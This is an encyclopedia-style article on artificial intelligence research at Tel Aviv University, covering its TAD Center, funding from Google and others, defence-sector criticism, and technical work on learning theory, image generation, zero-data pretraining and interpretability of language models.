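# Artificial intelligence research at Tel Aviv University

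## The School, the TAD Center and their ties to companies

Tel Aviv University has one of Israel's main groups of artificial intelligence researchers. Most belong to the Blavatnik School of Computer Science and AI (the School), which is part of the Faculty of Exact Sciences; others work in electrical engineering, statistics and the life sciences. Some of the university's researchers prove theorems about when a system that learns from examples will do well on new ones. Others build programs that recognise or generate images, study how language models work internally, or look for ways to fool and protect such systems. The university's separate Center for AI and Data Science (TAD) gives grants, computing power and advice to researchers across the campus.

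Nearly all of this work concerns neural networks. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic whose result depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. These start out random, so the output is useless at first. Training corrects them in small steps. A computer runs the network on some examples and measures how far the output is from the desired one, a quantity called the loss. It then uses calculus to work out whether slightly increasing each parameter would raise or lower the loss, shifts every parameter a little in the direction that lowers it, and repeats the process with new examples, often millions of times. Each step changes the parameters θ to θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the loss, ∇L its slopes and η the step size. A language model is a neural network trained this way to predict the next piece of a text, usually a word or part of one. To write, it predicts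 a piece, adds it to the text and predicts again. Today's language models use a design called the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. It alternates two kinds of layers. Attention layers move information between positions in the text, such as from a name to a later pronoun. Feed-forward layers process each position separately and hold most of the parameters.

### From the School to TAD

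Yishay Mansour, who works on machine learning and algorithms, joined the university in 1992 and was the School's first head, from 2000 to 2002, according to *Machine learning, Computer and Communication Networks*, a profile from Ramot, the university's technology-transfer company. The School is named after Leonard Blavatnik, a British-American industrialist who has also supported a research fund there since 2014. He pledged his first gift to TAD in August 2022. Tel Aviv University's *AI Center at TAU Receives Boost from Blavatnik Family Foundation* (2022) called the gift large without giving a figure, and announced minors in AI for students of economics, law, psychology and biology.

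The School recently added "and AI" to its name, and was using the new name by November 2025. That month its head, Roded Sharan, told the Israeli news site Mako that universities and skilled programmers mattered more than ever now that AI writes code, according to Tel Aviv University's *Computer scientists still essential in the age of AI* (2025).

Tel Aviv University's *About TAD Center for AI and Data Science* gives 2019 as TAD's founding year, but the university's *Call for Applications*, a job notice, gives 2020. The centre opened to the public in early 2021, with an official inauguration in March. Its first head was Meir Feder, an electrical engineer. By December 2025 Mansour had taken over, and the university was calling Feder the "founding head".

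### What TAD pays for

TAD works mostly through calls for proposals, and many of its grants pair someone who knows the methods with someone who has the data. The computer scientist Nachum Dershowitz and the biblical scholar Jonathan Ben-Dov received money for work on the Dead Sea Scrolls. The zoologist Yossi Yovel, the botanist Lilach Hadany and Amir Globerson of the School set out to decipher the ultrasonic clicks that stressed plants emit. Earlier work had shown that a learning algorithm could use the clicks to tell a dry plant from a cut one.

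The TAD Center funded 68 projects by 124 faculty members in its first two years, with more than 31 million shekels, according to Tel Aviv University's *Biennial Report*, which covers 2021 to 2023. Most of that money seems to have come from one grant. In 2021 TAD won the largest grant in a national competition for data science centres run by Israel's Council for Higher Education. The grant was worth 20 million shekels over four years, including the university's matching money. The sums listed for TAD's programmes reach 31 million only if the whole grant is included, which makes it roughly two thirds of the total.

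The national grant went to five projects with 28 faculty members. One was a centre, led by Globerson, for the theory of deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. Another concerned the use of neural networks across scientific research. The other three aimed to give researchers access to data: a hub for electronic medical records, a bank of brain scans meant to grow from 1,500 people to more than 10,000, and "virtual research rooms" where academics can use records from the Central Bureau of Statistics without breaching privacy.

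TAD's ordinary grants are much smaller. The 2023 round gave 15 regular and 6 seed grants, worth 3.2 million shekels in total. Tel Aviv University's *Announcing the Awardees of the 2025 TAD Center Research Grants* (2025) reported the same numbers of grants and a total of 3.56 million shekels, an average of about 170,000 each. Two of the 2025 grants funded joint projects between psychologists and Mor Geva, whose laboratory at the School studies the inner workings of language models. Tel Aviv University's *AI & Neuroscience Joint Grant Awardees Announced* (2026) reported that TAD and the drug company Teva added joint grants in AI and neuroscience of up to 120,000 shekels a year in February 2026.

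The centre also offers researchers practical help through its "Bridge" unit, which has a statistical laboratory and a team that helps lawyers, historians and social scientists analyse texts by computer. The laboratory contributed to more than 40 research projects between October 2021 and the 2023 report. Thirteen "communities", on subjects from natural language processing to urban planning, hold seminars. TAD also planned a programme for doctoral students with a strong background in the exact sciences that would double the scholarship from their home department.

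### Forty-eight GPUs

By 2023 TAD had bought six servers with eight GPUs each. A GPU is a chip that does many multiplications at once, which is most of what a neural network requires. A few dozen researchers shared the servers.

Training a language model takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each piece of text. If all 48 of TAD's chips were A100s, the chip maker Nvidia's leading model when TAD opened, and ran at 40 percent of their top speed, together they would perform about 6 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. At that rate, they could train a model with a billion parameters on 20 billion pieces of text in less than six hours. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI presented in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and learned from 300 billion pieces of text, so training it would take all 48 chips more than a year and a half. These rough estimates overstate TAD's capacity, because its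 servers ranged from low-end to high-end.

The hardware is good enough for experiments that test a theory, for training small models, and for analyzing models trained elsewhere. One server with eight A100s has enough memory to run an open model of 70 billion parameters, which takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Such machines can't train a language model that competes with those of the large companies. Two ways around this limit are Google's cloud, on which TAD offers its researchers time, and a proposed national supercomputer. TAD sat on the committee that proposed the plan for the supercomputer, a joint project of the Israel Innovation Authority, the universities and the army. MAFAT, the Defense Ministry's research and development directorate, represented the army.

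### Google's money and Google's people

Google has funded research through TAD from the beginning. In 2021, ten projects received 200,000 shekels each for two years under "AI for Social Good", with Google and TAD sharing the cost. They included work on the Dead Sea Scrolls, early warning of invasive fish in the Mediterranean, copyright in the age of synthetic data, and language models that carry out instructions. In 2023, Google provided 1 million dollars for a three-year programme to support research on sustainability and education, as well as graduate students from groups underrepresented in academia. In December 2025, Google.org, the company's philanthropic arm, provided another 1 million dollars for a new three-year programme. Tel Aviv University's *TAU and Google Launch a New Program to Advance Foundational Research* (2025) describes the new programme's subjects as core areas of AI,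 including language models, privacy and the efficiency of algorithms.

These are modest amounts. Each million came to a little over 1 million shekels a year at the exchange rates of the time, about a third of one ordinary round of TAD grants. Google's earlier programmes paid for applications that a company might support for the public good, but the latest one pays for research directly relevant to its products.

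Google and other companies have their names on programmes. The Russian-founded internet company Yandex has supported a machine-learning initiative at the School, and Teva contributed to TAD's cancer grants in 2022.

Shared staff tie the School to Google more closely than grants do. Mansour has held positions at Google Research, as well as at IBM, Bell Labs, AT&T and Microsoft. Globerson, Jonathan Berant, Tomer Koren and Geva have also combined posts at the School with research at Google. Tel Aviv University's *Our Researchers*, the School's list of 55 names, includes Yossi Matias, the vice president who heads Google Research worldwide. Matias represented Google, the donor, at the launches of 2023 and 2025.

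### Lior Wolf and the sale of Mentee

Lior Wolf, a professor at the School who works on computer vision, was a research scientist at Facebook AI Research, the laboratory of the company now called Meta. He then founded Mentee Robotics with two other computer scientists, Amnon Shashua and Shai Shalev-Shwartz, and became its chief executive. The company develops humanoid robots for warehouses and factories. It trains them in simulation so that it doesn't have to collect huge amounts of data from real robots, and it wants them to learn a new task after a person has demonstrated it a few times.

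On January 6, 2026, Mobileye (2026) announced that it would buy Mentee for 900 million dollars, about 612 million of it in cash and the rest in shares. Mobileye makes driver-assistance and self-driving technology, and Shashua is its chief executive. Mentee, then four years old, had raised a little over 40 million dollars and was valued at 162 million in March 2025, less than a fifth of the sale price, according to Globes' *Mobileye buys Shashua's Mentee Robotics for $900m*. Its robots were still in development, with series production planned for 2028. Globes put Shashua's share of the proceeds at 341 million dollars and listed Wolf among those who gained most. Because Shashua led Mobileye and stood to gain from the sale of Mentee, he took no part in the Mobileye board's decision. A committee of independent directors recommended the purchase, and Intel, Mobileye's controlling shareholder,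 approved it.

Wolf is now Mobileye's executive vice president for humanoids and also a professor at Tel Aviv, according to the company's *Prof. Lior Wolf*. He kept up university research during the Mentee years, at least formally. TAD awarded him and the physicist Yaron Oz a grant in 2023 to study chaos and turbulence, and in 2025 he and Gabriel Chodick of the medical faculty won another to predict whether treatment for a diabetic eye disease will fail. One of his doctoral students, Ameen Ali, held a scholarship from TAD and Google for work on making neural networks fairer.

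### Whether the ties are good for research

At the 2025 launch, Avinatan Hassidim, a vice president at Google Research, said that the relationship pools resources and knowledge around questions that matter to both sides. The university's president, Ariel Porat, cited scholarships for doctoral students and for young people from Israel's periphery as a benefit. Both statements come from an article that The Jerusalem Post published in collaboration with the university, so it is not an independent assessment. Wolf said he sold Mentee because Mobileye would give it access to AI infrastructure and to experience in bringing products to market. Access to infrastructure is a serious reason for the university's researchers to work with companies, since the university owns only 48 GPUs. Students also have an interest in these ties, since many of the School's graduates go on to high-tech companies.

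Company funding raises a worry about research agendas because a funder can steer a university simply by choosing what to pay for. Peli (2026) argues in *Tel Aviv University bemoans boycotts* that by cultivating arms companies, the university "signals which applications of scientific research it considers desirable". The same reasoning applies to Google, though less strongly while its grants remain so small compared with public money. Mansour's remarks at the 2025 launch show how far academic interests overlap with Google's. He wants a theory that explains why AI works so well, which is an academic question. He added that understanding how large language models train could make learning more efficient, and Google would profit from that too.

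The effect on a professor's time is harder to judge. Running a robot company leaves fewer hours for students, and Wolf's grants show only that he kept starting projects. Company ties can also affect independence, because a researcher who has a salary or shares from a company has a reason to avoid results that would hurt it. The Mentee deal used a recusal and a committee to deal with this kind of conflict, because company boards have to worry about lawsuits. Research papers usually have a weaker safeguard, which is that researchers state their employers and readers judge for themselves.

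### The defence sector

At TAD's launch, Feder listed defence and security systems among the fields that AI would change. He said the centre would foster collaboration with "the defense and other industries", the public sector and other universities, Rojkes Dombe (2021) reported in *Tel Aviv University launches new interdisciplinary center for artificial intelligence*. The launch took place during AI Week, an annual conference led by Isaac Ben-Israel, a retired major general and former head of MAFAT. Ben-Israel also sat on TAD's extended academic management.

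Critics have focused on the university as a whole. A committee at Radboud University in the Netherlands, which had an exchange agreement with Tel Aviv, examined the links in March 2025. Its report, *Opinion on Cooperation with Tel Aviv University* (Buydens, Leijenhorst et al., 2025), concluded that the university contributes "directly and specifically" to serious human rights violations by the Israeli state, and advised Radboud to suspend cooperation until Tel Aviv met certain conditions. The evidence includes investments by the university's venture fund, TAU Ventures, in a maker of drones that the army used in Gaza, and a start-up programme that serves the Shin Bet, Israel's internal security service. The report also lists degree courses for soldiers and a master's programme that trains cyber engineers for the army. It is much vaguer about joint research, with a one-line entry that mentions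 "several research collaborations" with the government and the army and refers to the university's general research page.

The university answered such charges in *A Direct Response to Boycott Criticisms*. It says that it has full academic independence from the government and the military, and that its researchers work with defence companies just as Stanford and MIT do with the American military. It adds that most of its engineers work on things like clean water, energy and medical diagnosis. It describes Erez, one of the courses for soldiers, as largely a humanities programme that teaches critical and ethical thinking to young people who are legally required to serve. The comparison with Stanford and MIT shows that defence research is normal at a technical university, but it does not answer the Dutch committee's objection, which concerns what the Israeli army does with the help it gets.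 The university's reply also does not mention TAU Ventures' investments.

The links have grown closer since. *How Tel Aviv University serves Israel's security state* (Rapoport and Porath, 2026) describes Shin Bet recruitment and military training programmes at the university. It appeared in July 2026 in +972 Magazine, which is critical of Israel's treatment of the Palestinians. In late October Porat created the post of vice president for industry relations and entrepreneurship and appointed Hagai Itkin to it. Itkin had chaired Ramot after 20 years in the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence agency, where he headed the technology division. In the first week of December the university and the Defense Ministry held their second DefenseTech Week on campus. Peli reports that one of the topics was "Autonomous Systems and AI-Driven Warfare".

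## Learning theory and computer vision: how models are trained

Gradient descent needs a loss whose slopes a computer can calculate. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by acting and receiving rewards, and it often has no such loss. A backgammon program, for instance, gets its reward at the end of the game and can't calculate how a slightly different style of play would have changed the result, which also depends on the dice and the opponent. In 1999 Yishay Mansour, Richard Sutton, David McAllester and Satinder Singh showed how such a program can still work out which way to adjust its parameters. All four listed AT&T Labs as their affiliation, although Mansour was already on Tel Aviv's faculty.

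The program follows a policy π, which gives the probability of action a in situation s and depends on the parameters θ. A change in θ alters the expected reward J in two ways: the program picks different actions, and those actions lead to different situations later. The second effect depends on how the world works, which the program doesn't know. Sutton, McAllester and colleagues, in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, proved that the slope of J is nevertheless

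∇J(θ) = Σₛ d(s) Σₐ Q(s, a) ∇π(a | s)

where d(s) is how often the policy reaches situation s, and Q(s, a) is the reward to expect after taking action a there. The slope of d doesn't appear. The program can therefore estimate the whole sum from experience, by acting, recording what happened and raising the probability of actions that turned out better than average. An older method, REINFORCE, already did this with raw rewards. Sutton and colleagues showed that a learned estimate of Q can help, and proved for the first time that a procedure of this kind converges to a locally optimal policy. Companies now use descendants of the method to train language models to reason.

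The best-known early result in computer vision came from a collaboration between Lior Wolf at Tel Aviv and three researchers at Facebook AI Research. *DeepFace* (Taigman, Yang and colleagues, 2014) describes a program that decides whether two photographs show the same person. The program fits a three-dimensional model to each face, uses it to turn the face to the front, and passes the result through a nine-layer network with more than 120 million parameters. The team trained it on four million photographs of more than 4,000 people, then the largest collection of labelled faces. On Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard test of the time, it judged 97.35 percent of the pairs correctly, compared with 97.53 percent for people.

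### Why networks with spare parameters generalise

DeepFace had about 30 parameters for every training photograph. A model with that many parameters can fit its training examples in endless ways, many of which would fail on new photographs. Ordinary networks can even fit examples with random labels, where there is no pattern to learn. Yet trained networks usually generalise, meaning that they do well on new examples. Engineers sometimes encourage this with regularisation, a penalty in the loss for complicated solutions, but networks often generalise without it. Many theorists concluded that gradient descent is inherently biased towards simple solutions, an effect they call implicit regularisation.

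Nadav Cohen of the School has worked on this since his years at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. According to Tel Aviv University, he joined the Institute in 2017 and the School in 2019. His website also lists him as co-founder and chief technology officer of Imubit, which uses neural networks to control manufacturing lines.

In *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019) studied a problem simple enough to analyse exactly. Cohen was one of the four authors, and the other three were at Princeton. The task is to fill the gaps in a table, such as viewers' ratings of films. This is impossible in general, but it can be done if the table is a sum of a few simple patterns. One pattern might be each viewer's liking for comedy multiplied by how comic each film is. Any table of numbers, or matrix, is a sum of such patterns, and each pattern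 has a strength, called a singular value. The rank of the matrix is the number of nonzero singular values. Here, a simple solution is one with low rank.

The authors wrote the table as a product of N matrices, W = W_N ⋯ W₁, and trained all of them from values near zero to match the known entries. This is a neural network of depth N without the non-linear steps. The matrices were large enough not to limit the rank, so a product of three could express the same tables as a single matrix. Any difference between depths therefore had to come from training. On random 100-by-100 tables of rank 5 and rank 10, depths three and four recovered the missing entries much better than depth two when few entries were known. When many were known, all three depths did well.

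The reason lies in how fast each singular value s changes during training:

ds/dt = N · s^(2 − 2/N) · g

Here g is the rate at which the loss would fall if that pattern became stronger. Replacing the matrices with single numbers shows where the exponent comes from. Let s be the product of N equal numbers w, so s = w^N. A small change in one of them changes s by w^(N−1) times as much. Gradient descent therefore moves each number at a speed of g · w^(N−1), which changes s at a rate of g · w^(2N−2). The N contributions add up to N · w^(2N−2) · g, which equals N · s^(2−2/N) · g.

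If two patterns have strengths 1 and 0.01 and the same g, they grow at the same speed at depth one, where the exponent is 0. At depth two the exponent is 1, and the stronger pattern grows 100 times as fast as the weaker one. At depth three the exponent is 4/3 and the ratio is about 464. At depth four the ratio is 1,000, and adding more layers never raises it above 10,000.

In training, all the singular values start near zero and barely change at first. The one whose pattern reduces the loss most grows fastest and speeds up as it gets larger, so that pattern can account for most of the known entries while the other values are still tiny. Once the loss is low, further training does little to increase the others. Arora and colleagues observed this on random tables and on 10,000 real film ratings. In a special case with a single measurement, they also showed that at depth three or more, a weaker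 pattern levels off at a limit however much the stronger one grows, and that more depth lowers this limit.

### Why no norm explains it

An older idea was that gradient descent minimises a norm, a single number for the overall size of a matrix. Something similar is true of ordinary linear regression. For products of two matrices, Suriya Gunasekar and colleagues had conjectured that this norm was the sum of the singular values. But Arora and colleagues found that when few of the matrix's entries were known, training produced a matrix with a lower effective rank but a larger sum than necessary, and they suspected that no norm could explain the results.

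Razin and Cohen (2020), both at Tel Aviv, proved the claim in the title of their paper, *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, using a two-by-two table. The top right and bottom left entries are 1, the bottom right is 0, and the top left, x, is missing. If x is 0, both singular values are 1 and their sum is 2. If x is 10, the singular values are about 10.1 and 0.099, so the table is close to a single pattern (rank one), but the sum is about five times as large. Minimising any norm keeps x within a bounded range, whereas the table approaches rank one only as x goes to infinity.

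Training sends x, the top left entry, to infinity from at least half of all random starts. This happens because of the sign of the determinant, which is top left times bottom right minus top right times bottom left. Every table that matches the three known entries has a determinant of −1. But when the table is a product of two or more matrices, its singular values change more slowly as they shrink and never cross zero, so the determinant keeps its starting sign, which is positive for half of all random starts. When it is positive, top left times bottom right must stay above top right times bottom left. Training pushes top right times bottom left towards 1 and the bottom right entry towards 0, so the top left entry must grow without limit, and every norm grows with it.

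The proofs cover a very simplified model in which the networks have no non-linear steps, the training steps are infinitely small, and neighbouring matrices start out "balanced", which is only roughly true of the small random values used in practice. It also isn't obvious what "rank" would mean for a language model. Razin and Cohen found the same tendency in tensor factorisation, which corresponds to a certain kind of non-linear network, but their evidence is experimental.

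### The group's work since 2025

Cohen belongs to Globerson's TAD project on the theory of deep learning. Tel Aviv University's *The Center for Theory of Deep Learning* lists nine researchers from computer science, electrical engineering and mathematics, including Mansour, Wolf and Meir Feder. They held their first retreat in February 2023 and their third in October 2025. Tel Aviv University's *Deep Learning Theory Retreat* lists nine talks at the third retreat. Cohen's students gave three, and Tomer Koren's students gave another three. Two talks were about applying neural networks to genetic sequences and evolutionary trees.

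One talk covered *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025), which compared gradient descent with "guess and check", a method that repeatedly draws all the parameters at random until they fit the training data. This is far too slow for large networks. But if it generalised as well as gradient descent, most solutions that fit the training data would also generalise, and the training method would hardly matter. Earlier experiments by other groups had given conflicting results.

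For products of matrices, the answer depends on the network's width and depth. As the inner matrices get wider, guess and check becomes no better than a single random draw that ignores the data. The entries of a very wide random product behave like independent random numbers, so fitting some of them gives no information about the rest. Gradient descent still generalises in a case of this kind. To the researchers' knowledge, this is the first proof that a network needs gradient descent to generalise. Extra depth helps guess and check, because a long product of random matrices is nearly always close to rank one. If the true table also has rank one, the chance that guess and check fails shrinks in proportion to 1/N. So part of the preference for simple solutions comes from depth itself, whatever the training method. The theorem on depth is narrower than the one on width, because it requires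 a linear network and a true table of rank one. The experiments used only five-by-five tables.

In January 2026 the group turned to the policy gradient. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) asked how a model can learn to reason step by step when only the final answer is rewarded. In their test problem, the model is given the links of two n-point chains in jumbled order, plus a starting point, and has to name the end of that point's chain. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no transformer of fixed depth can always do this in one step, but a one-layer transformer can if it writes down the points along the way. It would get the same reward if it moved back and forth along the chain before reaching the end. The group proved that the policy gradient leads a simplified one-layer transformer to take the direct route,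 provided that the training examples include enough easy ones that start near the end.

Without easy examples, the model barely changes for a time that grows exponentially with n. An untrained model that starts far from the end nearly always jumps around before reaching it, and is then equally likely to finish on either chain. The reward is therefore almost random, and the policy gradient is almost zero.

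The effect also appeared in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an open language model from Alibaba with 3 billion parameters, on systems of arithmetic equations. Trained only on problems of difficulty 15, it solved 52.9 percent of new problems at that level. Training on a mixture of difficulties 1 to 15 raised this to 96.2 percent, and a mixture that stopped at 10 still gave 91.6 percent. Training only on very easy problems also failed. The result is useful for choosing training data, though it comes from one type of puzzle and small models. All the researchers on both papers were at Tel Aviv, and their funders included TAD, the European Research Council, Google, Meta, Yandex and Amnon Shashua.

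### Textual Inversion

Vision research at Tel Aviv had meanwhile moved from recognising images to generating them. *An Image is Worth One Word* (Gal, Alaluf and colleagues, 2022) introduced Textual Inversion, which lets an image generator depict a particular subject, such as the user's cat. Rinon Gal did the work during an internship at Nvidia. Two of his co-authors were at Nvidia and the other four at Tel Aviv.

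The generator was a diffusion model, a network that starts from random noise and removes it in steps, guided by a text. Before a word reaches the main network, the program replaces it with a vector, a list of numbers that represents it. Textual Inversion adds one new word to this dictionary:

1. The user supplies three to five photographs of the object in different settings.
2. The program creates a placeholder word, S*, and gives it the vector of a rough description such as "cat".
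3. It takes a compressed version of one photograph, adds noise, and runs the generator to predict that noise, with a caption such as "A photo of S*".
4. It calculates how the error depends on the new vector and shifts the vector slightly to reduce it. The generator's 1.4 billion parameters stay frozen.
5. After 5,000 such steps, S* works in ordinary sentences, such as "an oil painting of S*".

Freezing the generator matters because a network retrained on a few pictures tends to forget other things it had learned. Gal and colleagues also found that using two or three vectors instead of one reproduced the object about equally well but made it harder to place in new scenes. Human-written descriptions of up to 30 words did worse on both counts. In a survey with 1,200 responses, people's rankings agreed with the automatic scores.

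Learning one object took about two hours on two GPUs. The method captured an object's general character better than its exact shape, and it couldn't put two learned objects side by side. Most of the published pictures were the best of 16 attempts. The researchers also warned that people could copy an artist's style without paying.

Other methods soon overtook it. DreamBooth, which Google researchers published later the same month, retrains the generator itself and reproduces objects more faithfully. Many users then moved to LoRA, which trains a small set of add-on parameters. Since 2025, leading image generators, including OpenAI's and Google's, have accepted reference photographs as part of the prompt, so most users no longer need to train anything.

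### Pretraining without natural data

Textual Inversion needed a few photographs, but Yoav Levine, who had earlier co-written a theorem on the limits of aligning language models, has since worked on training a model without any photographs or text. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) presented the method in September. Levine, Kfir Dolev and Nourya Cohen were at Tel Aviv, two authors were at Stanford, one was at a French physics laboratory and one was independent. Three of the authors had begun the work at Stanford's institute for theoretical physics.

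The system has two small transformers, a generator and a learner, which both start with random parameters. The generator writes short programs for a universal Turing machine, a simple computer that can in principle carry out any computation. The machine's language has eight basic instructions for things like moving along a tape, changing a number and repeating a loop, plus ten shortcuts. The program `+[.++]`, for example, prints 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 and so on. The learner practises predicting each next byte of the output, just as a language model predicts text. The generator then receives a reward for each program and adjusts by policy gradient. The system also reuses and mutates programs that did well earlier.

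The reward was the hard part. The group first considered rewarding output that the learner predicted badly, but a program could earn that reward by printing random bytes. They settled on

r = |∇L(y) · P(θ_half − θ_now)|

where ∇L(y) is the slope of the learner's loss on the output y, θ_now holds its current parameters, and θ_half holds their values halfway through the training so far. P scales each parameter by the step size that the training algorithm currently uses for it. The reward is high when a sequence would move the learner along the line it has been travelling. A sequence that the learner has mastered produces almost no slope, and noise produces slopes in unrelated directions, so both earn little. Because the formula takes the absolute value, a sequence that would push the learner straight back also scores well. The theoretical case for the reward is loose, and the group chose it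 after trying several at small scale.

Cowsik and colleagues tested the learner on real text, images, sound, code and DNA, all converted to bytes. Its predictions improved with the computing power C spent on self-play, and the loss followed the curve L(C) = E + A · C^(−α). An exponent α of 0.123, the figure for web text, means that ten times the computing power removes about a quarter of the loss above the floor E. The exponents are broadly similar to those in the literature for models that train directly on each kind of data, except for DNA:

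| Test data | Exponent, self-play | Exponent, direct training |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | 0.123 | 0.048–0.099 |
| Small photographs | 0.145 | 0.065–0.10 |
| Speech, 8-bit | 0.260 | 0.12–0.14 |
| C code | 0.116 | 0.17 |
| Formal mathematics | 0.129 | 0.17 |
| DNA | 0.435 | 0.01–0.06 |

To measure the generator's contribution, one baseline used the same machine but drew programs from a fixed distribution that favours short ones. Its predictions improved much more slowly. Self-play had produced a program for the Fibonacci numbers by round 512, while a search through 164 million programs from the fixed distribution found none. A second baseline, trained on artificial grammars, beat self-play on text and code but did much worse on images, music and speech.

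The exponents are weaker evidence. The same photographs gave 0.145 or 0.066 depending on the order of their bytes, so a rough match with published figures doesn't mean much. Natural data also had a small part in the experiment. No model trained on web text or DNA, but the group used results on both to choose settings such as the learning rate, so the tests on images and sound are cleaner.

A similar exponent doesn't make a similar model either, since it measures how fast the loss approaches its floor, not how low the floor is. Self-play can teach a model general habits of prediction, such as noticing repetition or nested structure, but not facts such as the capital of France, which can't be learned from the output of random programs. The models also had fewer than 25 million parameters, while GPT-3 was 7,000 times as large in 2020.

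Cowsik and colleagues therefore suggest self-play as a possible first stage before ordinary training. A model that began this way needed 320 million bytes of environmental sound to finish training, while one that started from random parameters needed 496 million. For images, the figures were 421 million and 588 million bytes. The gap in accuracy had narrowed considerably by the end of training, and the comparison excludes the computing power used for self-play.

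## What happens inside language and vision models

Training adjusts a network's parameters, but people can't tell from the training what any of them do, so interpretability researchers try to work that out afterwards. Researchers at Tel Aviv University started by marking the parts of an input that led to a model's answer. Since then they have located some of the knowledge inside language models and found ways to remove it, though some of the removed knowledge comes back.

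### Tracing an answer back to the input

An attention layer calculates how much information each position in the input should take from every other position. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) argued in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* that these attention weights explain much less about a network's output than they appear to. For example, when a network labels a photograph "dog", the largest weights may fall on the ears even if the ears did not determine the label. All three researchers were at Tel Aviv, and Lior Wolf was also at Facebook AI Research.

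An attention weight shows how much information moves, but not what the information is or whether it counts for or against the label "dog". It also leaves out everything the other layers do. A transformer has many attention layers, each with several "heads" that calculate separate weights. An older method, rollout, averages the heads and multiplies the results from layer to layer, as if attention combined linearly. Rollout often highlights irrelevant parts of a picture, and if the picture contains a dog and a cat, it produces the same map for both labels.

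Chefer and colleagues start from the label and work backwards. The label gets a relevance of 1, and every layer passes its relevance back to its inputs in proportion to what they contributed:

R_j = Σᵢ (x_j w_ji / Σₖ xₖ w_ki) · Rᵢ

Here x_j is an input, w_ji is the parameter that connects it to output i, and Rᵢ is the relevance of that output. The rule counts only positive contributions. If two inputs contribute 3 and 1 to an output with a relevance of 0.4, they receive relevances of 0.3 and 0.1, so the total stays the same.

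This rule runs into problems in two parts of a transformer. First, each layer's input is added to its output, and the two can nearly cancel. If they contribute 1,001 and −1,000 to a sum of 1, their relevance scores become just as large, and the calculation soon becomes unstable. Second, attention layers multiply two sets of calculated numbers, which doesn't preserve the total relevance. The method rescales the scores in both cases, so the input and output in the example each end up with about half the relevance.

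The method then multiplies each attention weight's relevance by a slope, which measures how much the label's score would rise if the weight increased. It discards negative results, averages across the heads and combines the layers as rollout does. This produces a heat map for whichever label the user chooses.

The researchers tested these maps by masking pixels in 50,000 photographs and measuring how well the network still classified them. If a map is good, accuracy should fall quickly when the most relevant pixels are removed first. The area under the accuracy curve was 17.0 percent for their method, 20.1 for rollout and 24.0 for raw attention. Accuracy should stay high when the least relevant pixels are removed first, and here the areas were 54.2, 53.1 and 45.6, a small advantage over rollout. The researchers also compared the maps with hand-drawn outlines of objects in 4,276 pictures.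 Their method classified 79.7 percent of pixels correctly, compared with 73.5 for rollout and 67.8 for raw attention. On film reviews, their method came closest to the passages people marked as reasons for the verdict.

The masking tests are more convincing because they measure what the network depends on, whereas outlines and marked passages reflect what people consider important. If a network recognised dogs by their leads, an accurate map would highlight the leads and score badly against outlines of the dogs. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), a review, still describes the method as important because it goes beyond visualising attention. The same three researchers later extended the method to models that combine images and text.

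### Feed-forward layers as memories

A heat map shows where a model found its evidence, but not what the model had learned about dogs. Mor Geva looked for stored knowledge in the feed-forward layers, which hold about two thirds of a typical transformer's parameters but had been studied much less than attention. In *How AI language models 'think'*, Geva recalls that she had earlier studied bioinformatics and analysed cyberattacks, and that both involved finding patterns in noisy data.

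Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, wrote such a layer as a sum:

FF(x) = Σᵢ f(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

The vector x represents the text up to the current position. Each kᵢ is a "key" and each vᵢ a "value", and training sets both. The product x · kᵢ is a score for how well the text matches the key, and f turns negative scores into zero. The layer then multiplies each value by its score and adds the results. If three keys score 2, −1 and 0.5, the output is 2v₁ + 0.5v₃. Other researchers had already noticed that this resembles a memory with searchable entries, but nobody had checked what the entries contained. All four authors were at the School. Geva and Jonathan Berant were also at the Allen Institute for AI, and Roei Schuster was also at Cornell Tech.

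The researchers randomly picked 10 of the 4,096 keys in each layer of a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia. For each of these 160 keys, they searched the training text for the 25 sentence beginnings with the highest scores. Graduate students in language processing then looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of the 25. They found at least one pattern for every key, with an average of 3.6, and these patterns covered 65 to 80 percent of the sentence beginnings.

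In layers 1 to 9, most patterns were superficial. One key in the first layer responded to texts that ended with the word "substitutes". Higher layers had more keys for subjects or meanings, such as television programmes or periods of time. Only one student examined each key, so the study doesn't show how often two people would find the same pattern.

To read the values, the researchers multiplied them by the matrix that the model uses in its last step to turn a vector into a score for every word. They then compared each value's top word with the word that followed the text that best matched its key. In layers 1 to 10 the two almost never agreed. In higher layers, agreement rose to 3.5 percent, against 0.0004 percent for random guesses. Some values predicted the next word far more often. The top word for one value in layer 15 was "part", which was the next word in 92 percent of the 50 texts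 that best matched its key, including one that ran "owing in large".

The upper layers store useful predictions, but few entries determine a layer's prediction on their own. A typical text activated between 10 and 50 percent of a layer's keys. In at least 68 percent of cases, the layer's top word differed from the top word of every value in it.

### How a model recalls a fact

Geva next studied how a model gets a fact out of this storage. Other researchers had found that editing a model could change a fact even in places where the fact didn't seem to be stored, so knowing the location wasn't enough. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) followed the information through two models, GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-J with 6 billion. Geva and two of her co-authors were at Google DeepMind, and another co-author,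 Amir Globerson, was at Tel Aviv and Google.

In one example, the model should complete "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". Early feed-forward layers add many facts about the company to the vector at "Music", the last word of its name. The researchers measured this by turning such vectors into word scores. For "Iron Man", the highest-scoring words in GPT-2 included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". Across all subjects, close to half of the top 50 words also appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. Switching off ten early feed-forward layers at the subject's last word cut that share by about 88 percent, while switching off attention layers cut it by less than 30 percent.

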